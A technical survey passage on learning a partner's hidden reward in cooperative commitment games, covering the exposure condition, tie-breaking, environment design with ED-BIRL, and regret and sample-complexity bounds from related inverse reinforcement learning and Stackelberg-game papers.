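The exposure condition is the assumption that fails here. Suppose L is rewarded and the learner guesses R. Opening only the right door is optimal under the guess but reduces the true reward by 1. The condition requires a response to this commitment that is optimal if L is rewarded and suboptimal if R is rewarded, but no such response exists when only the right door is open. The partner can still break ties at random, but the learner learns nothing about the reward from its choice.

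A learner who knew less about the game might find the room with the reward. As published, Algorithm 1 searches over rewards for every state, including the passages that the players enter only when both doors are open. If the linear program placed all the reward in one of the passages, the learner would open both doors, mistakenly expecting a reward there, and see which room the partner preferred. This remedy is unreliable because a reward for the passage that the partner chose would remain feasible. Whenever the linear program returned it again, the learner would open both doors and lose another 0.1.

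A learner who values information would open both doors deliberately. In the later *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening and colleagues let the learner choose environments to identify the reward as quickly as possible.

### Ties at the corners

A game can violate the exposure condition even when the partner has a real choice in every episode. After the three episodes described earlier, the learner in the three-room game knows that a ≥ c ≥ b. The corners of the feasible set are (1, 0, 0), (½, 0, ½) and the constant reward. Once the learner has discarded constant guesses, the linear program returns (½, 0, ½) with probability 3/8.

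Under this guess A and C are equally good, so any pair of doors is an optimal commitment, including B and C. If the learner opens B and C, the partner enters C, as the guess implies, so the learner gains no new constraint. The players lose 9, and the same thing can happen in any later episode. If the learner breaks its own ties at random, it opens B and C in a third of these cases. The average loss is then 3/8 × 1/3 × 9, or about 1.1 per episode. This loss continues forever, even though the learner has known since the third episode that it should always open A.

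Algorithm 1 does not specify how the learner should break such ties. If the learner went through the pairs alphabetically, it would open A and B and lose nothing, but only because the best room happens to come first in the alphabet.

The loss comes from planning with corners of the feasible set, because two of its three corners lie on the boundary where A and C tie. The set's centre of gravity, about (0.61, 0.11, 0.28), puts A strictly first, so a learner who plans with it opens A in every episode. Planning with the centre of gravity would not help in the two-door game, because there it gives both rooms the same reward and opening one door still looks better than opening both.

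The exposure condition is quite demanding, although Kleine Büning and colleagues describe their assumptions as mild. If a bad commitment has only one optimal response under the true reward, the condition requires that the commitment and this response not be jointly optimal under any non-constant reward. In games where play ends in one of several places, it is often easy to find a reward that violates this requirement by putting all the reward where the bad play ends. For the commitment to open B and C, that reward is (0, 0, 1). The learner also cannot check the condition directly, because it depends on the true reward, so it would have to check every reward that might be the true one.

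The condition is sufficient for success but not necessary. If the true rewards were (3, 1, 2) and the learner always broke ties alphabetically, it would lose nothing once it knew the ranking, even though the game still violates the condition.

### Results with an optimal partner

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested the loop in Maze-Maker and in randomly generated games, with an optimal partner and full information. The random games have 200 states and four actions for each player, again with γ = 0.9. The researchers drew the transition probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a common way to generate random lists of probabilities, and limited how much each player could influence the transitions. They drew each state's reward independently from a Beta distribution, which gives values between 0 and 1.

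The maximum-margin baseline used only the partner's first response. The researchers computed the best policy for the reward it inferred and measured that policy's regret. For the loop, they measured the regret of the commitments the learner played, so the regret included its mistakes while learning. Repeating the first commitment would have helped the baseline little, because an optimal partner would have changed its response only by breaking ties differently.

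Averaged over five runs, the loop's regret per episode fell notably in both environments and was significantly lower than the baseline's within a few episodes. The researchers plot these results but give no values in the text. Kleine Büning and colleagues' conference slides plot this comparison over 30 episodes, with regret on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that the learner appears to need responses to several different commitments before it can infer an approximately optimal reward.

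The learner likely makes progress within a few episodes because a complete response reveals so much about the partner's reward. The worst-case count of 10¹⁰⁰² episodes clearly does not explain this progress. In a random game, one deterministic response gives up to 600 non-trivial inequalities for 200 unknown rewards. The partner's actions in such a game generally lead to different next-state probabilities, so most of these inequalities give information about the reward. In Maze-Maker, the learner must open exactly two doors at every step, so in most cells it cannot take away the partner's choice as it can in the two-door game.

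Both environments are therefore favourable to a learner that never deliberately seeks information. Kleine Büning and colleagues do not report whether either satisfies the exposure condition. Five runs of this length also cannot show whether regret tends to zero or settles slightly above it, as it would if the learner kept returning to a corner with a tie that reduces reward.

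## Choosing commitments that make the response informative

The linear-programming loop never plays a commitment in order to learn from the response. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) had already studied a learner who chooses environments for this purpose. The learner sets the transitions, watches an optimal agent act under them, and then tries other transitions. No environment can rule out a constant reward or determine the reward's unit and zero point, but all other ambiguity about the reward comes from the choice of environments. A learner who can set the transitions freely can remove this remaining ambiguity to any desired precision by binary search. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to chosen tasks and suggests combining it with a game in which human and machine act together.

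Kleine Büning and colleagues study such a game and ask how much a single response can reveal.

### A response that only one reward explains

Their Theorem 2 assumes that the partner responds optimally and that the learner can induce any transitions. Under these assumptions, there is always a commitment with an optimal response that only constant rewards and rewards equivalent to the true one can explain.

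Take a game with three states, the true reward r = (0, 1, 2) and two partner actions, b1 and b2. The learner induces the following probabilities of moving to states 1, 2 and 3:

| Present state | Action b1 | Action b2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) |
| 2 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) |
| 3 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/3, 0) |

Suppose the partner plays b1 everywhere. The next state doesn't depend on the present one, so the states' values differ only by their immediate rewards. With γ = 0.9 the values are 9, 10 and 11, and b1 leads to an average value of 10. In state 1, b2 leads to 9/6 + 20/3 + 11/6 = 10, and in state 2 it leads to (9 + 11)/2 = 10, so the partner is indifferent in both. In state 3, b2 leads to only 9⅓. Playing b1 everywhere is therefore an optimal response.

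The learner sees this response without knowing r. Since differences in value equal differences in reward here, the usual inequalities simplify to

- r₁ − 2r₂ + r₃ ≥ 0 from state 1,
- −r₁ + 2r₂ − r₃ ≥ 0 from state 2,
- r₃ − r₁ ≥ 0 from state 3.

The first two conditions both hold only if r₂ is halfway between r₁ and r₃. The third rules out r₁ > r₃. Every feasible reward therefore has the form (x, x + d, x + 2d) with d ≥ 0, so it is either equivalent to (0, 1, 2) or constant.

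The general proof works the same way. For N states, Kleine Büning and colleagues choose N − 1 vectors that are orthogonal to both the true reward and the constant reward. These vectors add up to zero, so the corresponding inequalities can all hold only as equalities. The last vector is the true reward minus its average, which rules out the reversed reward. Action b1 leads to every state with equal probability. In each state, the probabilities for b2 are those for b1 minus one of the vectors, scaled down so that no probability is negative.

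The recipe starts from the true reward, because the learner needs it to make the partner exactly indifferent. A learner can therefore use the recipe to check a guess about the reward but not to find one. Checking a guess this way can also greatly reduce value. In the example, the average value over the three starting states is 10, but it would have been 19 if the learner had sent the partner to state 3 whatever the partner did.

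Kleine Büning and colleagues call the assumption about transitions very strong. Maze-Maker does not satisfy it, because a learner who unlocks doors cannot give the cart an equal chance of reaching every cell in one step.

### How the partner breaks ties

Theorem 2 guarantees one suitable optimal response, but the partner may choose another. In the example it is free to play either action in states 1 and 2, so it has four deterministic optimal responses:

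| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Share of normalised rewards that remain feasible |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | b1 | 0 (a line of equivalent rewards) |
| b2 | b2 | 0 (the same line) |
| b2 | b1 | 16% |
| b1 | b2 | 28% |

If the partner plays b2 in state 1 and b1 in state 2, the inequality from state 1 changes direction. Each choice then implies only that r₂ is at least the average of r₁ and r₃. The feasible set therefore includes (0, 0.8, 0.2), which makes state 2 the best instead of state 3.

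The problem gets worse in larger games. With N states and two actions, the construction makes the partner indifferent in N − 1 states. The reward is identifiable only if the partner plays b1 in all the tied states or b2 in all of them, which are just two of the 2^(N−1) ways to break the ties. With 392 states, as in Maze-Maker, a partner who tossed a coin in each tied state would make the reward identifiable with a probability below 10⁻¹¹⁷.

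In a game with three or more states, one deterministic response can identify a reward exactly only if the partner is indifferent between an action it took and some alternative. If the partner strictly preferred every action it took, a small change to any state's reward would preserve these preferences, so the changed reward would also be feasible.

This affects the paper's Corollary 2, which states that the learner can check in any single episode whether a guess is equivalent to the true reward. To do this, the learner plays the commitment that the recipe gives for the guess. It accepts the guess if the feasible set contains only constant rewards and rewards equivalent to the guess, and otherwise rejects it.

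Accepting is safe. The true reward is always feasible, so unless it is constant, it must be equivalent to the guess. (A partner with a constant reward can behave as if it had any reward, which is why Amin and Singh exempt constant rewards from their definition of identification.)

The learner can reject a correct guess. This happens when the guess (0, 1, 2) is correct but the partner plays b2 in state 1 and b1 elsewhere. Interpreting the response differently would not help, because the same response would be the only optimal one if the true reward were (0, 1.2, 2). The learner therefore can't always distinguish a correct guess from a slightly wrong one after a single episode. The proof covers a partner who plays b1 at every tie, and the corollary holds for such a partner.

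Repeating the commitment mostly solves the problem if the partner breaks ties at random each time, as Proposition 1 assumes. Once the partner has taken both actions in the same state, the learner can infer that they are equally good, and the inequality for that state becomes an equality. In the three-state example, a correct guess remains unconfirmed after n episodes only if the partner has given the same unhelpful response every time. This has probability 2/4ⁿ, which is 1/2 after one episode, 1/8 after two and 0.2% after five. Even with 392 states, the partner will have shown both actions in every tied state after 15 episodes with a probability of about 98%.

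The learner can rule out many wrong guesses immediately, because the partner does something that would be a mistake if the guess were correct. A nearly correct guess may never be ruled out this way. For example, if the true reward is (0, 1.2, 2), the partner gives the same response every time, and the guess (0, 1, 2) remains feasible. The learner can still reject that guess with growing confidence, because if it were correct, the probability of the partner giving that response five times in a row would be only about 1 in 1,000.

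Repetition does not help if the partner always breaks a tie the same way. The learner would then have to change the transitions slightly, so that b2 was a little worse in one episode and a little better in another. This would bound r₂ from above and below but wouldn't determine it exactly. A tie is easier to detect when the partner makes random mistakes, because such a partner plays equally good actions equally often.

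### Reducing uncertainty or reducing regret

In most games the learner can choose only from a limited range of environments, so it needs a criterion for comparing them. Suppose the partner in the three-room game has just chosen A over B, and the learner considers every normalised reward with a ≥ b equally likely. Three rankings remain, each with probability 1/3: A > B > C, A > C > B, and C > A > B.

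A common criterion is the expected information, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If the partner is optimal and gives one of two responses with probabilities p and 1 − p, the learner gains

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. If the learner opens A and C, the partner enters A with probability 2/3. If it opens B and C, the partner enters C with probability 2/3. Both pairs yield 0.918 bits.

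| Open doors | Expected information | Expected regret in this episode | Does the learner know the best room afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 bits | 1 | No |
| A and C | 0.918 bits | 0 | Always |
| B and C | 0.918 bits | 2 | In one case out of three |

Regret is measured in units where the three room rewards sum to one. B cannot be the best room, so opening A and C always includes the best one. Opening B and C excludes the best room if it is A, which has probability 2/3. In that case, A is better than the next-best room by an average of 1/3 per step. From the hall, a room's per-step reward is multiplied by nine, so the expected regret is 2/3 × 1/3 × 9 = 2.

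The two pairs also differ in how useful their information is later. After opening A and C, the learner may still not know how B compares with C, but this doesn't matter if A is the best room. After opening B and C, it usually still doesn't know whether A or C is best, which it needs to know to choose the doors.

Amin and Singh propose choosing the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the feasible set's volume, whatever the response. This criterion does not separate the pairs either, because both are certain to remove at least a third of the remaining rewards.

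Their rule is still a good way to narrow down the reward when that is the only goal. They prove that it nearly matches the best possible plan for n environments if it can use a logarithmic factor more than n. They approximated the rule by sampling environments and rewards, and tested it in 10 by 10 mazes where the learner could place the walls and rewards ranged from 0 to 10. When the learner saw only one maze, the best of 1,300 combinations of maze and selection rule still misjudged some square's reward by more than 5.

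### Environments where the current estimate would do worst

In their later work on environment design, Kleine Buening and colleagues choose environments by regret instead of information. In each round, the learner chooses an environment from a given set and watches the expert act in it alone. The learner gets a fixed number of demonstrations, and only the quality of its final reward estimate counts.

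The learner has a belief about the reward, in the form of a probability distribution. For an environment T and a policy π, the Bayesian regret is

BR(T, π) = E[ V∗(R, T) − V(π, R, T) ],

where the average is over rewards R drawn from the belief. V∗(R, T) is the best value that a player who knows R can achieve in T, and V(π, R, T) is the value of π. The learner selects the environment that achieves

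max over T of min over π of BR(T, π).

The inner minimum is easy to find because value is linear in the reward, so the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the lowest Bayesian regret. The rule therefore selects the environment in which acting on the current mean would lose the most expected value compared with knowing the true reward.

In the three-room game, the mean rewards for rooms A, B and C are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, and each pair of open doors is an environment. With A and B open, a player who acts on the mean enters A and loses nothing. With A and C open, the player also enters A but loses 1 on average, because C may be better. With B and C open, the player enters C and loses 0.5 on average. The rule selects A and C, although B and C would be equally informative.

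The rule also avoids the failure of the linear-programming loop in the two-door game. A single open door leaves the partner no choice, so the Bayesian regret is zero. With both doors open, the reward is worth 0.9, so a player who doesn't know which room has it loses 0.45 on average. The rule therefore selects both doors, and the partner's choice shows the learner which room has the reward.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer regret to entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, because some uncertainty is harmless. If no optimal policy visits a state in any available environment, learning that state's reward wastes demonstrations. Choosing environments by regret also tends to avoid those in which the expert can achieve nothing, because even a bad policy has little regret there.

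However, the rule does not account for the reward lost during the demonstration itself. Suppose the learner opens A and C and the partner enters A. The learner now knows that A is the best room and should open its door in every later episode. But the Bayesian regret is zero for every pair except B and C, where it is 0.75, so the rule has the learner open B and C next, with an expected loss of 3 in that episode. Opening B and C makes sense in environment design, because someone may later have to act where A is closed. In the cooperative game, the learner controls the doors and never needs to close A.

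### The ED-BIRL algorithm

ED-BIRL, short for environment design for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, combines the rule with a method that updates the learner's belief after each demonstration. In each round, the learner

1. draws a sample of rewards from its belief, given all demonstrations so far;
2. finds the environment in which the optimal policy for the sample's mean reward loses most on average across the sampled rewards;
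3. observes the expert in that environment and adds the new trajectory to its evidence.

When the budget runs out, the algorithm returns the final belief. Demonstrations from different environments are independent for a given reward and set of environments, so the learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. The algorithm can draw the sample in step 1 using the random walk over normalised rewards that Kleine Büning and colleagues had developed for the cooperative game.

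Step 2 is slow if the learner has to compare complete environments one at a time. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a faster approximation for cases where the learner can choose the transitions separately in each state. Commitments fit this case because the learner can choose which doors to open in one cell without affecting its choice in another.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove in Lemma 4.1 that if the rule finds no more regret, meaning that the maximin Bayesian regret is zero, the mean reward leads to an optimal policy in every environment in the set. The regret in each environment is an average of losses that cannot be negative, so if it is zero, the policy for the mean reward must be optimal under every reward that the learner still considers possible. These include the true reward, provided that the learner's prior and its model of the expert don't rule it out. ED-BIRL calculates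 the regret from a finite sample, so in practice a result of zero is only evidence that the condition holds.

The lemma guarantees too little for the cooperative game. It ensures that the learner knows what to do within each environment, but the learner must also choose between environments. Suppose the learner in the two-door game could open only one door at a time. The partner would never have a choice, so the learner would have nothing to learn from its responses, and the maximin Bayesian regret would be zero from the start. But the learner still wouldn't know which door to commit to, and would open the wrong one half the time.

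### How well environment design works

Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested ED-BIRL in their maze with three goals, where each goal gives a reward of 1 and lava gives −1. The learner could move obstacles and saw two trajectories in each maze it chose. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and the lava. A learner given the same maze each time found only the nearest goal. A learner given mazes with randomly placed obstacles also failed to find all three, partly because some of these mazes were unsolvable. In a second layout, random mazes still had not revealed all the goals after eight rounds. These are examples from individual mazes, so they don't show how often the method succeeds.

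A broader test used randomly generated environments with 50 states. The learner saw one trajectory per round for ten rounds, and the researchers tested its final estimate in 500 new environments. ED-BIRL lost less value on average over five runs than random selection or a single fixed environment, and it did so throughout.

For larger tasks, they replaced the belief with a collection of separate reward estimates, one from each environment seen so far. They tested this version, ED-AIRL, in a continuous maze and in four simulations of moving bodies. The learner chose from 20 environments and received 50 trajectories in total. The table gives the average score in ten new environments for each task, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of the expert:

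| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments (ED-AIRL) | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 | −86 |
| Random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 | −95 |
| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 | −97 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 22 | 27 | −14 | 130 | 69 |

Seeing the expert in several environments helped more consistently than choosing the environments carefully. ED-AIRL beat learning from one environment in every task, but random selection did slightly better than ED-AIRL in Hopper and HalfCheetah. ED-AIRL's leads over random selection in the maze and Swimmer were at most one and a half times their standard error, so chance could explain them. In Swimmer and Ant, copying the expert worked much better than inferring a reward.

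In a later comparison, choosing environments by the regret rule worked better than taking them in turn only when some environments were much more distinctive than others. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests both methods on sets of ten random environments. After 100 trajectories, it measures the loss in the worst of 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. When some environments were much more distinctive, this loss was 16.5 with the regret rule and 19.6 with taking turns. When all ten differed from one another about equally, the losses were 3.32 and 3.15, respectively.

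### Information that bounds the loss

In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) select the scenarios in which a human demonstration should be most informative. The human demonstrates a whole trajectory, rather than a single action in a single state as in most earlier methods. They illustrate the method in small grid worlds.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by several of the same researchers, focuses on gathering information about the policy the learner will use. The aim is a policy that, with high probability, loses at most a small amount of value. The researchers describe this guarantee as the first of its kind for active learning from imperfect demonstrations. They also show that an earlier rule of thumb for requesting trajectories can prevent learning altogether.

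*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* directly relates the learner's loss in an environment to how informative demonstrations there would be. Its expert prefers some randomness in its own play, so a small change in the reward changes its behaviour slightly. An environment is informative about a change in the reward if that change would noticeably alter the expert's behaviour there. The environment's information gain is large if it is informative about changes that previous demonstrations provide little information about. Once the learner has enough data, the value it would lose in an environment is at most that environment's information gain times a factor shared by all environments. Demonstrations in the environment with the largest gain therefore reduce the largest of these bounds.

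The learner first tries each environment in turn until its estimate is good enough to calculate the gains, then always picks the environment with the largest gain. From then on, its worst loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available.

In the comparison with the regret rule, this method had a loss of 2.93 when the environments were equally different and 13.6 when some were much more distinctive. Removing the first phase, which the guarantee requires, reduced the losses slightly further, to 2.86 and 12.6. In a test with 100 mazes, the version without the first phase needed 20 trajectories to match what taking turns achieved with 100 trajectories.

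That version often chose mazes that could not be solved, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider uninformative. If walls block every goal but the rest of the maze is open, the expert moves randomly, which shows the learner that all the squares the expert can reach have the same reward. This conclusion depends on the expert moving randomly when it is indifferent. An optimal partner that always breaks ties the same way might walk in one direction, and the learner could not tell whether the partner preferred that direction or was indifferent.

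These methods are designed to produce a reward estimate that works in every available environment, so, like the regret rule, they may use episodes on comparisons that a learner who controls the doors will never need.

### Measuring each player's influence

How much the learner can gain from any of these criteria depends on how far its actions change the transitions. To measure this, Kleine Büning and colleagues adopt a definition from earlier work on cooperation between two agents. The learner's influence is

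max over s, a, a′, b of Σ_s′ | P(s′ | s, a, b) − P(s′ | s, a′, b) |.

The learner's influence measures how much switching between two of its actions, a and a′, can change the probabilities of the next state when the current state and the partner's action b stay the same. It is the largest sum of absolute differences in these probabilities anywhere in the game. It ranges from 0, if the learner's actions never affect the next state, to 2, if changing its action can lead to a completely different next state. The partner's influence is defined the same way, with the roles swapped. In Maze-Maker, unlocking the door that the partner tries to use shifts at least 0.8 of the probability from one cell to another, so the learner's influence is at least 1.6.

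A learner with zero influence is in the same position as a spectator. Its regret in this game is always zero, despite the remaining ambiguity about the partner's reward, because all commitments have the same value.

If the partner has no influence, the learner alone determines what happens and has the greatest need to know the reward. But the partner's responses then carry no information about the reward, so the learner can only guess.

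Between these extremes, the measure is a poor guide to how much the learner can find out, because it records only the largest effect in a single state. In the two-door game, both players have the maximum influence of 2, yet the linear-programming loop keeps opening the wrong door in half of all episodes. The partner has influence only when both doors are open, and the loop never opens both. Regret bounds based on influence would need a finer measure that accounts for whether the commitments the learner plays leave the partner a meaningful choice.

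## How many interactions are needed

Proposition 1 guarantees that the linear-programming loop's average regret tends to zero, but its proof allows an astronomical number of bad episodes first. Much smaller limits exist for a closely related problem, introduced in Amin, Jiang and Singh's *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner acts on behalf of a human in a series of tasks. Each task has its own transitions and task reward, and the learner knows both. The human also has a hidden reward that stays the same across tasks. For a self-driving car, the task reward might be for parallel parking, while the hidden reward covers courtesy towards pedestrians and other vehicles. In every task, the human's optimal policy maximises the sum of the task reward and the hidden reward.

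The hidden reward gives each state a number between −1 and 1. Amin, Jiang and Singh fix the arbitrary constant by setting the reward of one reference state to 0. This leaves d unknown numbers, or 391 for a game with as many states as Maze-Maker. The learner can also recover the scale of the hidden reward by comparing it with task rewards of known size. It could not do this in the cooperative game, which has no task rewards.

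### Tasks that the learner sets

A learner who may choose any task can find the hidden reward by binary search, using the same simple environment every time. In each state other than the reference state, the human can stay or move to the reference state, which they cannot leave. The learner gives each of the other states a task reward and the reference state none. The human stays in a state if its hidden and task rewards add up to more than 0, and leaves if the total is less than 0.

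Suppose a state's hidden reward is 0.3. With a task reward of 0, the human stays, so the hidden reward is at least 0. With a task reward of −0.5, the human leaves, so the hidden reward is at most 0.5. Task rewards of −0.25 and −0.375 then narrow the range to between 0.25 and 0.375. The midpoint, 0.3125, is off by about 0.01.

The human's starting state is random, and a demonstration shows the learner how often the optimal policy visits each state on average, so the learner can answer the question for every state from one demonstration. After n demonstrations, every midpoint is within 1/2ⁿ of the true value. Four demonstrations are enough for an accuracy of ε = 0.1 and seven for 0.01, whether there are ten states or ten thousand. In general, the number of demonstrations needed is O(log(1/ε)), meaning at most a constant multiple of log(1/ε).

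### Tasks that somebody else sets

A learner that cannot choose its tasks may never identify the reward, for example if it faces the same task every day. In that example it can still avoid further mistakes by copying the first demonstration, so Amin, Jiang and Singh measure learning by the number of mistakes. In each task the learner proposes a policy. If the policy's value is more than ε below the optimum, the human counts a mistake and demonstrates the optimal policy for that task. Values in this setting are multiplied by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.9 a shortfall of 0.1 corresponds to a loss of 1 in ordinary discounted value.

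The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that contains the hidden reward θ. It plans as if the reward at the centre, c, were the true one. Let R be the task reward, let x list the discounted visits to each state under the learner's policy, times 1 − γ, and let x* list the same for the human's policy. After a mistake,

- (θ + R)·(x* − x) > ε, because the human's policy is better by more than ε under the true reward;
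- (c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0, because the learner's policy is the best one for c.

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the task reward and gives (θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε. The hidden reward θ must therefore lie on one side of a plane through the ellipsoid's centre c. The learner discards the half of the ellipsoid on the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

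Each cut multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). This is a reduction of at least 4.4% for d = 10, but the guarantee falls to 0.13% for d = 391. The volume also has a floor. A discarded reward θ′ satisfies (θ′ − c)·(x* − x) < 0, so (θ − θ′)·(x* − x) > ε. The absolute values of the entries of x* − x add up to at most 2, so θ′ differs from θ by more than ε/2 in at least one state. All rewards closer to the truth than that survive every cut, and they take up at least as much room as a ball of radius ε/4. The algorithm starts with a ball of radius √d, the smallest that contains every reward with entries between −1 and 1. Comparing the two volumes gives

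number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

For ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,065 mistakes at d = 10 and about 2 million at d = 391. Any number of tasks can pass between mistakes, so the bound does not limit the number of tasks.

Amin, Jiang and Singh show that, in the worst case, every algorithm makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes, which is several hundred for d = 391 and ε = 0.1. They imagine an adversary who asks about one state at a time and sets the task reward so that both answers are equally likely given what the learner has seen. The learner is then wrong half the time. One pass through all d states causes about d/2 mistakes and halves the range of possible rewards for each state, and the adversary can make about log(1/ε) passes. The questions are the same as in the binary search, but the learner gets one answer per task instead of 391.

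The ellipsoid accounts for most of the gap between several hundred and 2 million. The learner could instead keep the exact set of remaining rewards and plan with its centre of gravity. A cut through the centre of gravity of a convex set removes at least 1/e, or 37%, of its volume in any number of dimensions. With the rest of the argument unchanged, the bound falls to about 2.2 d ln(4/ε), or roughly 3,100 mistakes for d = 391. The drawback is again the computation, because the centre of gravity is hard to compute, whereas a short formula gives the next ellipsoid.

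People can demonstrate a single run more easily than a complete policy. In the version for trajectories, the learner acts, and the human intervenes when an action is worse than the best one in that state by more than ε. The human then demonstrates from that state, because a run from the beginning might never reach it and, with bad luck, could earn less than the learner's own run. Each demonstration lasts ln(12/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, rounded up, or 48 steps for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. A single run is only a noisy sample of the optimal policy, so the learner averages over a batch of runs, whose size grows with 1/ε², before it makes a cut. With high probability, the learner then makes at most on the order of d²/ε² mistakes, up to logarithmic factors.

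### Why the mistake bound does not carry over

In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the human responds to each mistake by showing the learner what it should have done, which eliminates the guess that caused the mistake. In the cooperative game, the partner plays its best response to the learner's commitment and does not signal when that commitment is poor. To give equally useful feedback, the partner would have to demonstrate the best joint policy, including the commitment the learner should have made.

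In the two-door game, a learner that had opened the wrong door could tell from the best joint policy that it should have opened the other one. But the partner just goes through the open door, as the learner expected.

The proof fails at the step that makes the cut. Let x now list the visits under the joint policy that the learner planned for its guess c, and let y list those under its commitment and the partner's actual response. The partner does at least as well as planned, so θ·(y − x) ≥ 0, and c·(y − x) ≤ 0 as before. If the partner does exactly what the learner planned, y − x is zero and gives no cut, even if the commitment lost a lot of value. Even when y and x differ, the partner may have improved on the plan only slightly. Without a margin of ε, the volume has no lower bound, so the number of cuts is unlimited.

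### When the partner's skill hides the reward

The number of interactions needed depends on the structure of the reward. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) studies a leader and a follower who share a reward that only the follower knows. In each round, the leader acts once and the follower responds optimally. The leader then sees a noisy reward, so it has more evidence than the learner in the cooperative game. The reward is linear in d unknown parameters. Even in this simple setting, the number of rounds the leader needs for a low average regret ranges from constant to exponential in d.

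In an easy case, the leader picks a direction a, the follower picks a direction b, and the reward is θ·(a + b) for a hidden direction θ. The follower picks θ whatever the leader does. A leader that sees this choice exactly can copy it from the second round on and has no further regret. If the leader sees the choice with some noise, it can average what it sees over the rounds, and its total regret after T rounds grows no faster than log² T. If it ignored the follower's choices and relied on the rewards, its total regret would grow like √T.

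In a hard case, the leader again picks a, while the follower picks a number b between 0 and 1. The reward is

(1 − b) θ·a + b(1 − Δ).

The follower can choose b = 1, which replaces the result of the leader's action with a safe payoff of 1 − Δ, and it does so whenever θ·a is lower than that. If Δ = 0.1 and the leader's direction is more than about 26 degrees from θ, the leader sees b = 1 and an average reward of 0.9, and learns only that this direction was wrong. A random direction is close enough with probability 1 in 20 if θ has three entries, about 1 in 5,200 if it has nine, and about 1 in 30 million if it has 19.

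Zhao and colleagues prove that reaching an average regret of ε can take at least on the order of (1/ε)^((d−2)/2) rounds, where d is one more than the number of entries in θ. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is 10⁸ rounds, ignoring constant factors. They call this effect the curse of expertise. In their driving example, other drivers who always brake in time keep a self-driving car from learning that its lane changes are too aggressive. If the follower let the leader choose b as well, the average regret would fall roughly in proportion to d/√T.

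A poor search method can make an easy game hard. In another of their examples, the leader can learn θ in a single round by playing a = 0, which makes the follower's response reveal it. But this action cannot earn the highest possible reward. Many learning algorithms are optimistic, meaning they play the action that would be best under the most favourable parameters still possible. An optimistic leader therefore never plays a = 0 and faces the hard case instead. The linear-programming loop fails in the two-door game for a similar reason.

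### Finding a commitment from responses alone

Other researchers have studied leaders who learn only from the follower's best responses, in games where the two players have different payoffs. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) cites Letchford and colleagues (2009) and Peng and colleagues (2019) as examples. The leader may randomise over its actions. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) explains that the leader's possible strategies divide into regions, one for each follower action, where that action is the best response. Each response shows the leader which region its strategy is in. If two strategies lead to different responses, the leader can find a boundary between them by binary search.

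Applied to the three-room game, this idea can reveal more than any fixed pair of doors. Suppose the rewards are (3, 1, 2) and the learner already knows that a ≥ c ≥ b. It commits to opening A and B with probability p, and B and C otherwise. The partner knows p but has to choose between the first and the second open door before it sees which pair is open. The first door leads to A with probability p and otherwise to B. The second leads to B with probability p and otherwise to C. The partner prefers the first door when p exceeds

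(c − b) / ((a − b) + (c − b)),

which is 1/3. By trying p = 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and 5/16, the learner narrows this threshold to between 0.31 and 0.375. Further episodes would determine how far c lies between b and a as precisely as the learner liked, and this identifies the reward up to equivalence. But the first four episodes alone have a total regret of about 43, and the learner already knew that it should open A.

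The number of responses can become very large in bigger games. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier algorithms may use exponentially many samples because they rely on limiting assumptions and ignore the finite precision with which the leader represents its strategies. The paper's own algorithm drops these assumptions and balances the number of samples against the probability that it terminates.

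To choose among the regions, a leader also needs to know its own payoffs, but the follower's responses may not reveal them if the payoffs are shared and hidden. Suppose one of the leader's actions in a one-shot game gave both players a bonus of 5 whatever the follower did. The bonus could change the leader's best commitment but would never change the follower's response, so no number of responses would reveal it. In the game that Kleine Büning and colleagues study, rewards belong to states, so the learner can avoid this problem if it can make the partner choose between the states that the learner's actions lead to.

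### Estimating the feasible set from samples

A learner who knows the transitions and sees complete responses gets exact inequalities from every episode. If it has to estimate the transitions and the expert's policy, it needs many samples just to find out which rewards are feasible. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner draws a sample by naming a state and an action. It then observes a next state and an action that the expert would take in the named state. Metelli and colleagues prove that estimating the feasible set to accuracy ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, requires at least on the order of

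(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

samples for a task with S states, A actions and H steps. Sampling every state and action equally often comes within logarithmic factors of this minimum.

With 392 states, four actions, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression is about 6 × 10¹⁰, again before any constant factor. The S in the brackets makes up nearly all of the second factor. Each state-action pair has S next-state probabilities, which the cooperative learner already knows. Under partial information, however, it still has to estimate the partner's response from trajectories.

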